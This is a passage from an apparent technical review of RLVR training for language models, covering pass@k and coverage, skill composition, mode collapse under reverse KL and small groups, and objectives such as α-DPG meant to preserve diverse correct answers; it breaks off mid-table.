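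The mathematics of p* also treats each prompt separately, while a network uses the same weights for all of them. An update that makes one solution more likely changes the model's outputs on many other prompts. It can raise the success rate on a problem for which the model has never produced an accepted output, or lower it on one the model used to solve. Benchmarks mostly test problems outside the training set, for which RLVR's objective sets no target. Gains and losses on those problems depend on how learning generalises, which can't be predicted from p*.

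### What a large sampling budget measures

The remaining premise relies on two inferences that can be wrong: that many failed samples prove a model can't solve a problem, and that one success among many samples proves it can.

Lucky guesses inflate pass@k when answers are short. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) argues that on maths problems with numerical answers, pass@k at a large k partly reflects the number of tries. It proposes Cover@τ, the share of problems on which at least a fraction τ of the outputs are correct. Suppose model A has a 0.2% chance of guessing the answer to each problem on any one try, while model B solves 60% of the problems half the time and never solves the rest. With 4,096 samples per problem, A's pass@k is almost 100% and B's is 60%. On Cover@0.1, A scores 0% and B still scores 60%.

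Yue and colleagues checked for lucky guesses by reading solutions by hand. On GSM8K, they looked at problems that a model solved in some attempts but fewer than 5%. The base model had 25 such problems, and 24 of them had at least one solution with correct reasoning. On AIME 2024, the same was true of five of the base model's six clear cases. The curves also crossed on code benchmarks, where passing every unit test by luck is nearly impossible. Guessing is therefore unlikely to explain the whole result, although the hand-checked sample was small and did not cover every benchmark.

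Training can also make a model usable for a task by raising its success rate from one in a million to one in two. Without that increase, a user would need about a million samples to find one success, and a verifier to identify it. Many uses allow only one attempt or have no verifier, so for them a model that succeeds once in a million tries can't do the task, whatever its pass@1,000,000.

The fall in average pass@k can also hide real gains. According to *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026), large sampling budgets matter most on prompts that the base model solves unreliably. Training can destroy coverage on those prompts, and this loss can outweigh gains on problems that the base model never solves.

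*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tested for such gains by tracking a fixed set of problems that the base model initially failed to solve. Some became solvable during ordinary RLVR, but part of this could be chance, because problems chosen for their failures tend to show better results when tested again. In a second experiment, the researchers restricted updates to prompts with no successes in eight attempts, and pass@256 rose above the base model's on two difficult benchmarks. Updates on prompts with higher success rates could lower it. This experiment is more convincing because pass@256 was measured on the whole benchmark, so the selection of failed problems can't explain the rise.

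### Longer and broader training

Supporters of the expansion view argue that most RLVR runs are too short. ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning) is the main attempt to test this. It combines GRPO with dynamic sampling, the KL penalty, the resets described above, and a looser upper clipping limit that lets the probability of unlikely tokens rise more in each update. Its developers argue that long training can let a model solve problems that the base model fails even with extensive sampling. In their question-by-question comparison, Wu and colleagues found support for this on a few dozen problems, but much larger losses elsewhere.

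Long training also has diminishing returns. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) report in *BroRL* that ProRL levelled off after about 3,000 steps. They continued training from that point with either the usual 16 samples per prompt or 512.

| Continued training | Hours | Maths | Code | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 61.7 | 52.0 | 61.3 |
| 535 steps, 16 samples per prompt | 134 | 62.0 | 52.7 | 61.5 |
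| 191 steps, 512 samples per prompt | 174 | 63.0 | 54.2 | 63.1 |

Their explanation is that an update can take probability away from correct outputs that the group missed. A correct output with a probability of 1% is absent from 85% of groups of 16, but from only 0.6% of groups of 512. In a simplified simulation with single tokens, no correct token lost probability when groups were very large. Real models improved by about one or two points over the starting checkpoint. Liu and colleagues mostly measure pass@1, so their results show that small groups can cause accuracy to plateau, but provide little evidence about coverage.

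Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, try to reconcile the two sides with a two-stage account. Training first concentrates on answers the model already finds, which narrows its coverage. If it continues long enough, rarer and better options can grow, which widens coverage again. They derive this from the average change in a token's logit, the score that the softmax turns into a probability. With a learning rate η, a token v with probability π(v) and advantage A(v) changes by

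η·π(v)·[(1 − π(v))·A(v) − Σ π(u)·A(u)], summed over the other tokens u.

If the advantage is the reward minus the average reward, the terms π·A sum to zero over all tokens, and the expression reduces to η·π(v)·A(v). A rare token's probability therefore changes slowly even when its advantage is large, because the policy seldom samples that token.

For example, a solution might begin with a common step (probability 0.50) that leads to success 60% of the time, a bad step (0.49) that does so 10% of the time, or a rare step (0.01) that does so 95% of the time. At first, the common step's logit rises about 20 times as fast as the rare step's. Once training has raised the common step's probability to 0.98 and lowered the bad step's to 0.01, the common step's success rate is barely above the average, and the rare step's logit rises more than twice as fast as the common step's. If the rare step's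 probability reaches 0.10, the common step's success rate falls below the average and the common step starts to lose probability.

This second stage occurs only if the rare option earns a higher reward. Two first steps can differ in how often they lead to success, but two complete correct outputs both get a reward of 1, so the reward doesn't favour the rarer one. The second stage can also be very slow. In the example, the rare step's logit rises more slowly than in the first stage, and in a real run the policy may have stopped sampling that step. Yao and colleagues derive the result for one-token outputs, without clipping or a KL penalty.

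Measurements don't consistently show that order. Wu and colleagues tracked a 1.5-billion-parameter model over 300 steps of DAPO. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, the model had gained 13 problems and lost 22 by step 30, compared with the start of training. By step 300 it had gained 5 and lost 61, and pass@256 had fallen from 88.0% to 79.7%. On AIME 2025 and Minerva, expansion came before shrinkage, with coverage rising above its starting level at some intermediate checkpoints and ending below it. A run of 300 steps may be too short to reach the second stage.

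*Ring-Zero* (2026) also found early expansion, in a trillion-parameter model. Pass@1024 rose in the first part of training and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept climbing. In the paper's interpretation, a discovery phase was followed by a sharpening phase. These runs suggest that the direction of change depends on the model, the problems and the length of training, and that not all RLVR follows the same sequence of stages.

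### New skills from old ones

Sharpening single steps can also make whole solutions possible. Wang and colleagues trained models only on single operations, and the models went on to solve chains of operations that they had previously failed in every attempt. Both views accurately describe this result, since training only improved steps the models already knew, as the sharpening view holds, and the models can now solve new problems, as the expansion view holds.

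In experiments with invented algebraic systems, the success rate on whole problems correlated with the product of the success rates on their steps, with coefficients between 0.69 and 0.96. RLVR also lowered the success rate on some problems, including some with a single step. This can happen because RLVR maximises the average reward, which can rise even if success on a few problems falls.

Multiplying success rates works only if the model attempts every step. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, tested whether RLVR can teach a model to combine skills. They invented 25 functions that transform strings, for example by reordering characters, and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. They first taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct each function by fine-tuning. Then they hid the definitions and trained the model with GRPO on problems that nest one function inside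 another, rewarding only a correct final string. They tested the model on functions that had not appeared in this second stage.

| Second stage of training | Two functions | Three functions | Four functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO on single functions | under 25% | near 0% | near 0% |
| GRPO on two-function problems | 64% | about 30% | 15% |
| Filtering and fine-tuning on two-function problems | 15% | at most 2.6% | – |

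Training on pairs thus helped with triples and quadruples, which the model had never practised. Before this stage, its accuracy on them was 5% and 1%. Many errors before RLVR came from ignoring the nesting or misunderstanding how the functions were related. Afterwards, most errors were mistakes on single functions. The skill of combining also carried over to Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. A model that had learned Countdown's basic skills, but had practised combining only on strings, reached 35% on the harder Countdown problems.

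Yuan and colleagues think the sharpening view rests partly on easy benchmarks. Where the base model already had a high pass@k, RLVR mainly made its correct answers more frequent, but on nested problems where the base model's pass@k was near zero, RLVR raised it substantially. They call the effect of averaging over both kinds of problem a "reranking illusion".

Training on single steps was enough in the algebra experiments but not in the string experiments. This may be because the algebra models already knew how to work through an expression step by step and only needed to do the steps more reliably. The string model often failed to combine the functions at all. The results of *OMEGA* (2025), a study of maths problems, are closer to those of the string experiments. RLVR on isolated skills often raised accuracy on those skills above 69%, but in almost all cases the models failed on problems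 that required two of them together. Accuracy on problems that needed a new strategy stayed near zero in most settings.

*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) notes that rewards and verifiers may be easier to design for small tasks. If models could combine the skills learned on those tasks without practicing the combinations, developers could train on the small tasks alone.

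A model's ability to combine skills can still depend on the form of the problem. *How Does RL Induce Skill Composition?* describes each Countdown solution as a tree of operations. After RLVR, models handled more numbers and unfamiliar tree shapes, but they learned shallow, balanced trees before deep, lopsided ones. They remained weak on right-leaning trees, even when they did better on left-leaning trees of the same depth.

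Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, provide evidence for a more limited role. They taught Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct arithmetic modulo 11 with the numbers replaced by arbitrary symbols. Some problems ask for the result of a series of operations, which suits working forwards. Others give the result and ask for the starting number, which suits working backwards. They fine-tuned the model on problems of two to five steps, then applied RLVR to problems of six to nine steps.

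A model that had learned only to work forwards levelled off at about 60% accuracy, and one that had learned only to work backwards at about 50%. A model that had learned both reached at least 95%, mainly because RLVR taught it which method suits which problem. The models also got better at carrying out the methods they knew, but Krishnamurthy and colleagues saw no new method emerge. Their runs lasted at most 1,000 steps and used a KL penalty with β = 0.05.

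New procedures did emerge in a longer experiment. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a small network from scratch, so they knew everything it had learned from. Its training data were chains of single rewriting steps on strings, such as replacing "dff" with "b". During RLVR, the network had to reduce a long string to one target symbol within 256 tokens. Solving the harder problems one step at a time takes more tokens than that, so the network had to find valid shortcuts that combine several steps.

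On the two hardest levels, the pretrained model solved none of the 32 problems with 1,024 samples per problem. After GRPO, the model solved problems at these levels with 16 samples. For about the first 5,000 updates, it mostly got better at single steps. Combined steps then became more common, and by about update 12,500 they outnumbered single steps. The model reused many shortcuts across problems, which suggests that it had learned general rules rather than finding a new shortcut by luck each time.

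Filtering and fine-tuning on the same prompts improved faster at first and then stalled. The reward tested only the format and the final symbol, so some accepted outputs contained invalid shortcuts, and fine-tuning copied these along with the useful steps. GRPO also uses the failures. If n of the G outputs in a group pass, and a certain shortcut appears in k⁺ of the successes and k⁻ of the failures, the update favours the shortcut in proportion to

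k⁺/n − k⁻/(G − n).

Suppose that 2 of 8 outputs pass, and that an invalid shortcut appears in one success and five failures. The shortcut's share of successes minus its share of failures is 1/2 − 5/6, which is negative, so GRPO makes the shortcut less likely. Fine-tuning on the successes would make it more likely.

Pretraining also affected the outcome of RLVR. Abdulsalam and colleagues varied how often the pretraining data contained steps that shorten a string, and how often such steps followed one another. Combined steps emerged reliably only when pretraining included enough sustained runs of shortening steps. The same number of shortening steps scattered among other steps was not enough.

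A repeat of the experiment used Qwen3-4B, first fine-tuned to simplify logic circuits by removing one gate at a time. Before RLVR, the model rarely solved the circuits that required shortcuts, even with 1,024 samples. After RLVR, it solved 57 of 160 with 16 samples. On 7 of 9 test circuits, it also correctly applied a simplification that no training example had demonstrated or required.

This is strong evidence that RLVR can teach a model procedures that it almost never used before training. However, the starting model's failures depend on the token limit, and with more tokens it might solve the same problems one step at a time. The trained model can solve them in fewer steps, which is an improvement, but a narrower one than solving new kinds of problems.

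Performance can also rise suddenly after a long period without progress. Sun and colleagues saw this on programming puzzles. They found the same pattern when they trained a model to write code that simulates bouncing balls, and when they used a 14-billion-parameter model from another family. They interpret the sudden rise as the discovery of new procedures. In one of these runs, continued training after the rise caused performance to collapse.

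Several of these successes depended on fine-tuning that first taught the model the right components. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026), which builds on the string task, also taught the components by fine-tuning and found that RLVR then improved accuracy across different depths of nesting. Without such preparation, RLVR can make little progress when correct attempts are too rare. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), RLVR alone stayed below 3% accuracy on string problems with four nested functions after 80 million tokens of training. A supervised warm-up on combined functions brought accuracy to about 40%, and RLVR then raised it to about 50%. With a simpler set of functions, accuracy was 48% after the warm-up and 61% after RLVR. Most of the improvement came from the warm-up, so the final score alone would overstate RLVR's contribution.

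### Larger models and open problems

Apart from *Ring-Zero*, these experiments use open models with at most 32 billion parameters, and most of the controlled studies of new skills use models with 8 billion or fewer. Larger models start with more knowledge and more ways to combine it, which could leave RLVR less to add or give it more to build on. Wu and colleagues found that 14-billion-parameter models both gained and lost fewer problems than smaller ones, but they also differed in starting model and training recipe.

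By late 2026, AI systems had settled problems that had been open for decades. The New York Times (2026) reported in "How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science" that in October OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that solving the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time. In "The Exponential Time Refutation", the computer scientist Lance Fortnow (October 2026) noted that the proof was checked in Lean and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. No earlier text contained this proof, so the system can't have copied it.

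That rules out the crudest version of the sharpening view, in which a trained model only repeats solutions from its training data. But the proof could still have come from knowledge acquired in pretraining, RLVR, a search over many attempts, or a combination of these. To separate them, a developer would have to give the system's base model the same problem, tools and number of attempts, and compare versions of the system with and without RLVR.

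## Why training keeps fewer correct answers than the target contains

The filtered target p* keeps every correct answer the base model can produce, in the same proportions. Models trained with RLVR often keep far fewer, and their pass@k at large k can fall below the base model's. Researchers call this mode collapse, meaning that the policy concentrates on a few outputs although many others are equally acceptable. Possible causes include the objective, the network's limits, the path training takes and the small number of outputs sampled at each step.

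### Two directions of KL divergence

The KL divergence between a policy π and the target p* has a forward and a reverse direction:

forward: KL(p*‖π) = Σ p*(y|x) · log [p*(y|x) / π(y|x)]

reverse: KL(π‖p*) = Σ π(y|x) · log [π(y|x) / p*(y|x)]

The forward divergence, which researchers call mode-covering, averages over the target's outputs. It is large when π gives almost no probability to an answer that is common under p*, so minimising it spreads the policy over all the target's answers. The reverse divergence, which they call mode-seeking, averages over the policy's own outputs. It is large when π often produces something that is rare under the target, but an answer that π never produces adds nothing to the sum. A policy can therefore keep the reverse divergence fairly low while producing only a few of the target's answers.

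The reverse KL divergence, KL(π‖p*), is unusable with p* as the target. A language model gives every output some probability, including the rejected outputs, to which p* gives none. The sum therefore contains a division by zero, which makes the divergence infinite. It is infinite whether a policy passes half the time or 99.9999% of the time, so it can't rank the two policies. The forward divergence, KL(p*‖π), is finite for both.

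Dymetman shows that even the tilted distribution p_β, which approaches p* as β shrinks, is infinitely far from it in the reverse direction. In the forward direction the distance is

KL(p*‖p_β) = log(1 + e^(−1/β)·(1−Z)/Z).

With Z = 0.5 and β = 0.1, this is only 0.00005.

The usual RLVR objective minimises the reverse divergence from the tilted distribution, KL(π‖p_β), which is finite because p_β gives rejected outputs some probability. This direction is convenient because training can estimate it from the policy's own outputs, while the forward direction requires samples from the target. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) gives the example of planning a route through 20 cities, which has about 10¹⁸ possible tours, too many to enumerate.

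The direction of the KL divergence makes no difference if the policy matches its target exactly, since both divergences are then zero. It matters when the policy falls short, and reverse KL, the mode-seeking direction, is not always worse. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reverse KL can move a model towards new behaviour without disturbing what it already knows, whereas forward KL may take probability away from older knowledge. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) compared the two directions for the penalty that ties the policy to a reference model. Reverse KL worked better for maths, probably because forward KL kept the outputs more random than was useful. That experiment measured distance from the reference model, not from p*, so it doesn't show which direction better preserves correct answers.

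### From a small β to a few answers

Dymetman argues that a small β pushes training towards a few answers when the network can't represent p*. The argument has four steps, with different kinds of support:

1. When β is small enough, any fixed advantage in acceptance outweighs closeness to the base model. This is proved.
2. A language model can easily learn to repeat one accepted answer. This is an observation about how such models work.
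3. The model may be unable to represent p*. This is proved for some constructed cases and unknown for most real tasks.
4. Training therefore drifts towards a few answers. Dymetman calls this a "qualitative prediction", not a guarantee.

The first step follows from comparing the objective for two policies. If acc(π) is the probability that the verifier accepts an output from π, then

J(π′) − J(π) = [acc(π′) − acc(π)] − β·[KL(π′‖π₀) − KL(π‖π₀)].

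As β falls, the second bracket counts for less. In the five-output example, a policy of roughly (0.19, 0.41, 0.33, 0.03, 0.04) is close to p*, with a total variation distance of 0.07, and passes 93% of the time. The lopsided policy, which gives the third output 88% of the time, has a distance of 0.54 but passes 98% of the time. Their divergences from the base model are 0.44 and 1.22, so the lopsided policy has the higher J whenever β is below 0.05/0.78, or about 0.064. Many training runs use a β far below that.

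However, p* has a higher J than either policy at small β, so the argument holds only if the model cannot represent p*. Statisticians call this misspecification.

Repeating one answer is easy because the model only has to make a single next token very likely at each position. To match p*, it must also compute how likely each possible next token is to lead to an accepted output. Lin, Jaech and colleagues (2021) prove in *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives* that this can be infeasible. In their example, each text is a logical formula followed by variable values that make it true. A short program can check such a text, but to write one from left to right, a model must determine before writing the first value whether any continuation will work, which amounts to solving the satisfiability problem.

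Lin and colleagues prove that no autoregressive model (one that writes token by token) of manageable size and running time can produce exactly these texts. For a related distribution, such a model can't approximate the next-token probabilities within a constant factor. The proofs assume that no efficient program can solve satisfiability, even with a moderate amount of precomputed help. Kim and colleagues prove a similar result for filtered models, assuming that P ≠ NP.

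These are worst cases, and they don't show that p* is unattainable for an ordinary maths problem with an answer key. Lin and colleagues also find that a model can avoid this limit by writing intermediate text before its answer, as reasoning models do. It can then produce distributions of answers that a model answering directly can't. But p* covers the whole output, including the working, so the same difficulty can arise at the first token of the working.

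### A model with 27 outputs

Dymetman tests the argument on a model small enough to compute exactly. Each output is a sequence of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, so there are 27 possible sequences. The verifier accepts the nine whose first and last tokens match, and about 35% of the base model's outputs pass. The policy's last token depends only on the middle one, so the policy can't link the last token to the first. Training starts at the base model and follows the exact gradient of J, without sampling.

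| 1/β | Entropy of the trained policy | Most probable sequences |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.52 | 000 (37%), the rest spread over many sequences |
| 5 | 1.10 | 000 (63%), 111 (20%), 222 (14%) |
| 10 | 0.22 | 000 (97%), 020 (1.7%), 010 (0.5%) |
| 100 | 0.04 | 000 (99.6%) |

Entropy measures how spread out the policy is. For p*, it is about 2.0 in the same units. At 1/β = 5, three sequences hold 97% of the probability, and at 1/β = 10, one sequence does. The policy's total variation distance from p* first falls as rejected outputs disappear, then rises to about 0.67. The closest policy Dymetman found under the same restriction is at a distance of 0.37. The pattern was the same for eight randomly generated base models.

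The restricted policy with the lowest forward divergence from p* passes only 39% of the time, so someone who needs just one accepted sequence would be better off with the collapsed policy.

The restriction on the policy explains only part of the collapse. For a given middle token, the policy's choice of last token cannot depend on the first. For every output to pass, each middle token must therefore always appear with one fixed first token and one fixed last token. There are three middle tokens, so a policy whose outputs all pass can produce at most three sequences, such as 000, 111 and 222.

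Neither the restriction nor the objective requires the further drop from three sequences to one. A policy that divides its probability among 000, 111 and 222 in the base model's proportions also passes every time. It is closer to the base model than a policy that always gives 000, so its J is higher at every positive β. Those three sequences hold about 51% of p*, so this policy is about 0.49 away from p*. The restriction and the objective can therefore account for the increase in distance from 0.37 to about 0.49, but the rest of the increase, to 0.67, happens because training doesn't find the best policy available.

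Dymetman calls this second kind of failure the optimisation gap. It also appears when the restriction is removed and the policy can represent p*. At small β, the pressure towards accepted outputs is so strong early in training that the policy moves towards a single sequence before it can get near p*. Starting from a solution for a moderate β greatly reduces this collapse, so the outcome depends on the path training takes.

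### How common answers pull ahead

The 27-output model collapses with exact gradients, so sampling noise can't be the only cause. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, identify a cause in the gradient itself. They study a softmax policy with a separate score for each output, trained on expected reward without a penalty. If the policy's success rate is p, the log-ratio of two accepted outputs i and j changes at the rate

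(πᵢ − πⱼ)·(1 − p).

The rate is positive when i is the more common output, so i becomes even more likely relative to the other output, although both earn the same reward. With probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1 and a success rate of 50%, the rate is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. With the same probabilities and a success rate of 99%, it is only 0.002. Most of the concentration on a prompt should therefore happen while the policy still fails often.

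GRPO weakens this slowdown. It divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, √(p(1−p)), which turns the factor 1 − p into √((1−p)/p) when groups are large. As the success rate p rises from 50% to 99%, that factor falls tenfold instead of fiftyfold, so common answers keep gaining probability relative to rare ones for longer.

Sinha and colleagues call collapse inevitable under expected reward and say that a KL penalty only opposes the pressure toward it. The derivation supports inevitability only for training without the penalty. With the penalty, the objective has a single optimum, which preserves the base model's proportions among correct answers, although training may not reach it. The derivation also doesn't account for the fact that a real network shares its weights across outputs.

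Lochab and colleagues argue that training loses correct answers because they all earn the same reward and each update uses a finite sample. If two correct answers start out equally likely, the exact gradient keeps them that way, but a finite group will usually contain more copies of one than of the other. In a simulation with three correct answers and a uniform start, GRPO collapsed onto whichever answer was sampled more often by chance. Once an answer's probability is far below 1/G, where G is the group size, the answer rarely appears in a group and has little chance to recover.

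Indifference alone doesn't push a policy towards collapse, but it lets small differences from the starting model or from chance grow unchecked.

### What a small group misses

Plyusov and colleagues put more weight on sampling. Suppose a policy succeeds with probability p, and a rare kind of correct solution accounts for τ of that probability. The chance that a group of G outputs changes the policy without containing the rare solution is

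(1−τ)^G − (p−τ)^G − (1−p)^G.

The first term is the chance that the rare solution is absent from the group. The other two terms remove groups in which every answer passes or every answer fails, since these produce no update. Medium-sized groups are the most likely to reinforce common solutions while missing the rare one, because very small groups often produce no update and very large ones usually include the rare solution.

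They tested this by training Qwen2.5-7B with five group sizes. The second column below gives the formula's result for a success rate of 50% and a rare solution with a probability of 1%. The last two columns give their average results over six maths benchmarks.

| Group size | Chance of an update that misses the rare solution | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | – | 10.9% | 70.5% |
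| 2 | 49% | 36.2% | 75.0% |
| 4 | 84% | 36.4% | 71.1% |
| 8 | 92% | 37.3% | 64.1% |
| 16 | 85% | 38.4% | 67.5% |
| 32 | 72% | 39.2% | 70.1% |

Coverage is lowest at a group size of 8, where the formula gives the highest risk. The match is partly luck, because other values of p and τ would move the peak. But correct solutions that were rare under the base model also lost the most probability at a group size of 8, as the explanation predicts. Groups of 2 gave nearly all the improvement in pass@1 and raised pass@256 above the base model's, so higher accuracy doesn't have to reduce coverage.

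Two other changes raised pass@256 without enlarging the group. At a group size of 8, lowering the learning rate raised pass@256 from 64.1% to 69.2% and slightly increased pass@1. The groups were just as likely to miss rare solutions, but each update reduced the probability of those solutions by less. Adding a KL penalty raised pass@256 to 72.0% and left pass@1 almost unchanged.

The benefit of the penalty fits Dymetman's argument that a stronger tie to the base model limits collapse. But Yue and colleagues found much lower pass@128 with a small penalty than with none. *SAGE* (2026) argues that the penalty stabilises training but reduces exploration, because it multiplies the base model's probabilities and so leaves rare solutions rare. That could explain why a model fails to gain coverage, but not why its coverage falls below the base model's, because the tilted distribution's pass@k is never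 lower than the base model's.

Training can reduce coverage even when a prompt has only one correct answer. Plyusov and colleagues also trained a model on mazes in which the verifier accepted only the shortest path, a single sequence of moves. For each maze, p* consists of that one answer, so concentrating on one answer is correct. Pass@k still fell early in training. By the end, pass@256 was between 67.3% and 76.9% depending on the group size, barely above pass@1. The policy had become almost certain of its answer to each maze, including the mazes it got wrong.

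### The first step of a solution

To find out where a model loses solutions, researchers need a task for which they can list every correct answer. Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, use the number puzzle Countdown. They group solutions by "entrance", meaning the first number and operation. For example, "4 ×" is one entrance for making 24 from 4, 5, 7 and 9. The probability that a model solves a puzzle through a given entrance is the probability that it chooses that entrance multiplied by the probability that it then finishes correctly.

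The experiments included training Qwen2.5-3B with PPO and examining a public series of models trained with GRPO. Coverage here is the average share of all valid solutions that appear in 320 samples.

| Model | pass@1 | Coverage of solutions |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, step 50 | 5.1% | 33.7% |
| PPO, step 275 | 28.5% | 11.1% |
| GRPO, step 25 | 12.1% | 46.7% |
| GRPO, step 450 | 42.9% | 26.8% |

Harder puzzles don't explain the drop. On the 58 puzzles that the PPO model solved at both steps, coverage fell from 56% to 29%.

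Almost all of the drop in the probability of valid solutions occurs at their start. Zhou and Li took valid solutions written by a solver program and measured the probability the model assigned them early and late in training. Under PPO, the average probability per token fell by a factor of about 90 for tokens up to the first operation and by a factor of 1.3 for tokens after it.

The model could still finish many of the solutions it no longer started on its own. When Zhou and Li gave the PPO model an opening such as "Let me try: 4 *", it completed a valid solution with that entrance 21% of the time, compared with 2% without the opening. At step 50, supplying the opening had worked only 11% of the time, so the model had become better at finishing solutions while choosing from fewer entrances. For 28 entrances that it had used at step 50 but never used in 320 samples at step 275, it succeeded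 53% of the time when given the opening. Asking the model for a different method barely raised coverage.

Every complete correct solution gets the same reward, but some first steps earn more reward on average because they lead to success more often. Suppose two methods are equally common in the base model and succeed 90% and 80% of the time. Their shares of the accepted outputs are 53% and 47%, so p* keeps both. Suppose also that training can change how often the model chooses each method, but not how well it carries them out. Maximising J then scales each method's share in proportion to e^(success rate/β). At β = 0.01, the better method becomes e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as common as the other.

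This is a realistic version of Dymetman's argument. A policy that can't remove its errors can still raise its acceptance rate by abandoning the more error-prone of its two methods. If training also makes the model better at both methods, the gap between their error rates narrows, and training favors the more reliable method less strongly.

Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, prove a general version of the calculation. With a fixed KL penalty, nearly all the probability goes to one strategy when the difference in reward is large enough relative to β. They also prove that, under assumptions about the learning rate and output length, GRPO and two of its variants concentrate on a single strategy with high probability.

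Huang and colleagues found that accuracy eventually dropped abruptly in two model families, even with a KL penalty, and they attribute the drop to the loss of strategies. Narrowing doesn't always reduce accuracy so quickly. Zhou and Li's PPO model lost two thirds of its coverage, but its pass@1 fell only from a peak of 32% to 28.5%.

The PPO run used no KL penalty, so this kind of narrowing can happen without one. It also sampled only one output per prompt at each step, which makes rare first steps easy to miss. But the pattern appears in larger models too. Zhou and Li compared 7- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen models before and after RLVR on six maths benchmarks. The entropy of the first calculation fell by 30% and 41%, respectively, while pass@64 hardly changed. On one word problem about baking cookies, the 7-billion-parameter base model worked backwards from the final count in 10 of 64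 attempts, and the trained model never did. The first step matters less in these problems than in Countdown because their longer solutions leave more room for later mistakes.

The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model lost much less variety than the Qwen models. Its pass@1 rose from 51% to 61% during RLVR, while the entropy of its first calculation fell by only about 10%. The earlier stages of Olmo's training may have helped, but its data and training recipe also differ from Qwen's, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

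Fine-tuning on Countdown tests more directly whether the loss comes from a limit on what the network can represent. Zhou and Li fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the starting model of the GRPO series, on several solutions per puzzle. It reached 71% coverage with a pass@1 of 33%, compared with 27% coverage and a pass@1 of 43% after GRPO. Fine-tuning on one solution per puzzle gave 47% coverage, and fine-tuning on eight gave 77%. A network of this size can therefore produce far more of the correct solutions than it does after RLVR, so on this task the training method explains more of the loss than any limit on the network does.

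## Objectives that preserve more of the correct answers

Models trained with RLVR produce fewer different correct answers than they could, so researchers have tried changing the objective. Their proposals differ mainly in how the model should divide probability among accepted outputs. Some keep the base model's proportions, as p* does, while others give accepted outputs equal probability, or favour rare answers or answers that resemble human work.

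### Training towards p* directly

Minimising the forward divergence KL(p*‖π) calls for samples from p*. Kruszewski and colleagues sample from the current policy instead and correct for the difference. Their method, α-DPG (the letters stand for distributional policy gradient), repeats these steps:

1. Sample a few outputs per prompt from the policy π and run the verifier on them.
2. Estimate the acceptance rate Z as the average of π₀(y|x)·v(y,x)/π(y|x) over those outputs. Dividing by π corrects for having sampled from the policy and not from the base model.
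3. For each output, compute the ratio p*/π, which equals π₀·v/(Z·π).
4. Raise the ratio to the power 1−α, subtract 1, and cap the result at 10. This is the output's score.
5. Subtract the average score of the other outputs for the same prompt, and use the difference as the advantage in an ordinary policy-gradient update.

The runs used only four outputs per prompt, which gives a rough estimate of Z. A more careful estimate from 128 base-model outputs brought no clear benefit.

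The setting α, between 0 and 1, controls how much the ratio matters. The table shows step 4 applied to the lopsided policy from the five-output example, which puts 88% of its probability on one correct answer.

| Output | Policy | p* | Score, α = 0 | Score, α = 0.5 | Score, α = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (accepted) | 0.05 | 0.20 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 0.001 |
| Second (accepted) | 0.05 | 0.44 | 7.80 | 1.97 | 0.002 |
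| Third (accepted) | 0.88 | 0.36 | −0.59 | −0.36 | −0.001 |
| Fourth and fifth (rejected) | 0.01 each | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

At α = 0, the average score under the policy is 0, and the third output scores below that. Training makes this output less likely even though it is correct, because the policy produces it too often. The same happens at α = 0.5, where the average is −0.19. At α = 0.999, all accepted outputs score about 0 and rejected ones −1, which is the usual binary reward shifted down by one. The average is then −0.02, so training makes the third output even more likely.

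Values very close to 1 still differ from one another on real proofs, because small differences per token multiply. If the base model gives each token of a 300-token proof 5% more probability than the policy does, the whole proof is 2.3 million times as likely under the base model. Raised to the power 0.01, that factor is still 1.16.

The cap in step 4 weakens updates toward answers the policy rarely samples. In the exact forward-KL gradient, a large score makes up for how rarely such an answer is sampled. Suppose an answer has a probability of 10% under p* and 0.1% under the policy. Its ratio is 100, but at α = 0 the cap cuts its score from 99 to 10, so the update toward it is about a tenth as strong as it should be. Kruszewski and colleagues accept this because training without the cap was unstable when α was 0.5 or less.

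Fine-tuning on filtered outputs also lowers KL(p*‖π), but those outputs come from a fixed pool sampled from the base model. The verifier may reject most of that pool, and the model can overfit to the rest. α-DPG instead samples new outputs during training from a policy whose outputs pass the verifier increasingly often.

### One penalty for wrong answers, another for wrong proportions

α-DPG minimises a quantity called the α-divergence, which for α strictly between 0 and 1 is

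D_α(π, p*) = [1 − Σ π(y|x)^α · p*(y|x)^(1−α)] / [α(1−α)].

As α approaches 0 this becomes the forward divergence KL(p*‖π), and as α approaches 1 it becomes the reverse divergence KL(π‖p*). Kruszewski and colleagues prove that it splits into two parts. Write a for the policy's acceptance rate and π′ for the policy after filtering. Then

D_α(π, p*) = (1 − a^α) / [α(1−α)] + a^α · D_α(π′, p*).

The first part penalises probability on rejected outputs, and the second penalises wrong proportions among accepted ones. At α = 0 the first part is −log a, and the formula becomes the identity that Kim and colleagues used to design GUARD. As α approaches 1, the first part grows without limit, roughly as (1−a)/(1−α), while the second stays finite. The objective then depends almost entirely on the acceptance rate, which is why α-DPG becomes ordinary reward maximisation.

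A small example shows the ranking change. There are three possible outputs, the verifier rejects the second, and p* is (0.5, 0, 0.5).

| Policy | Accepted | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
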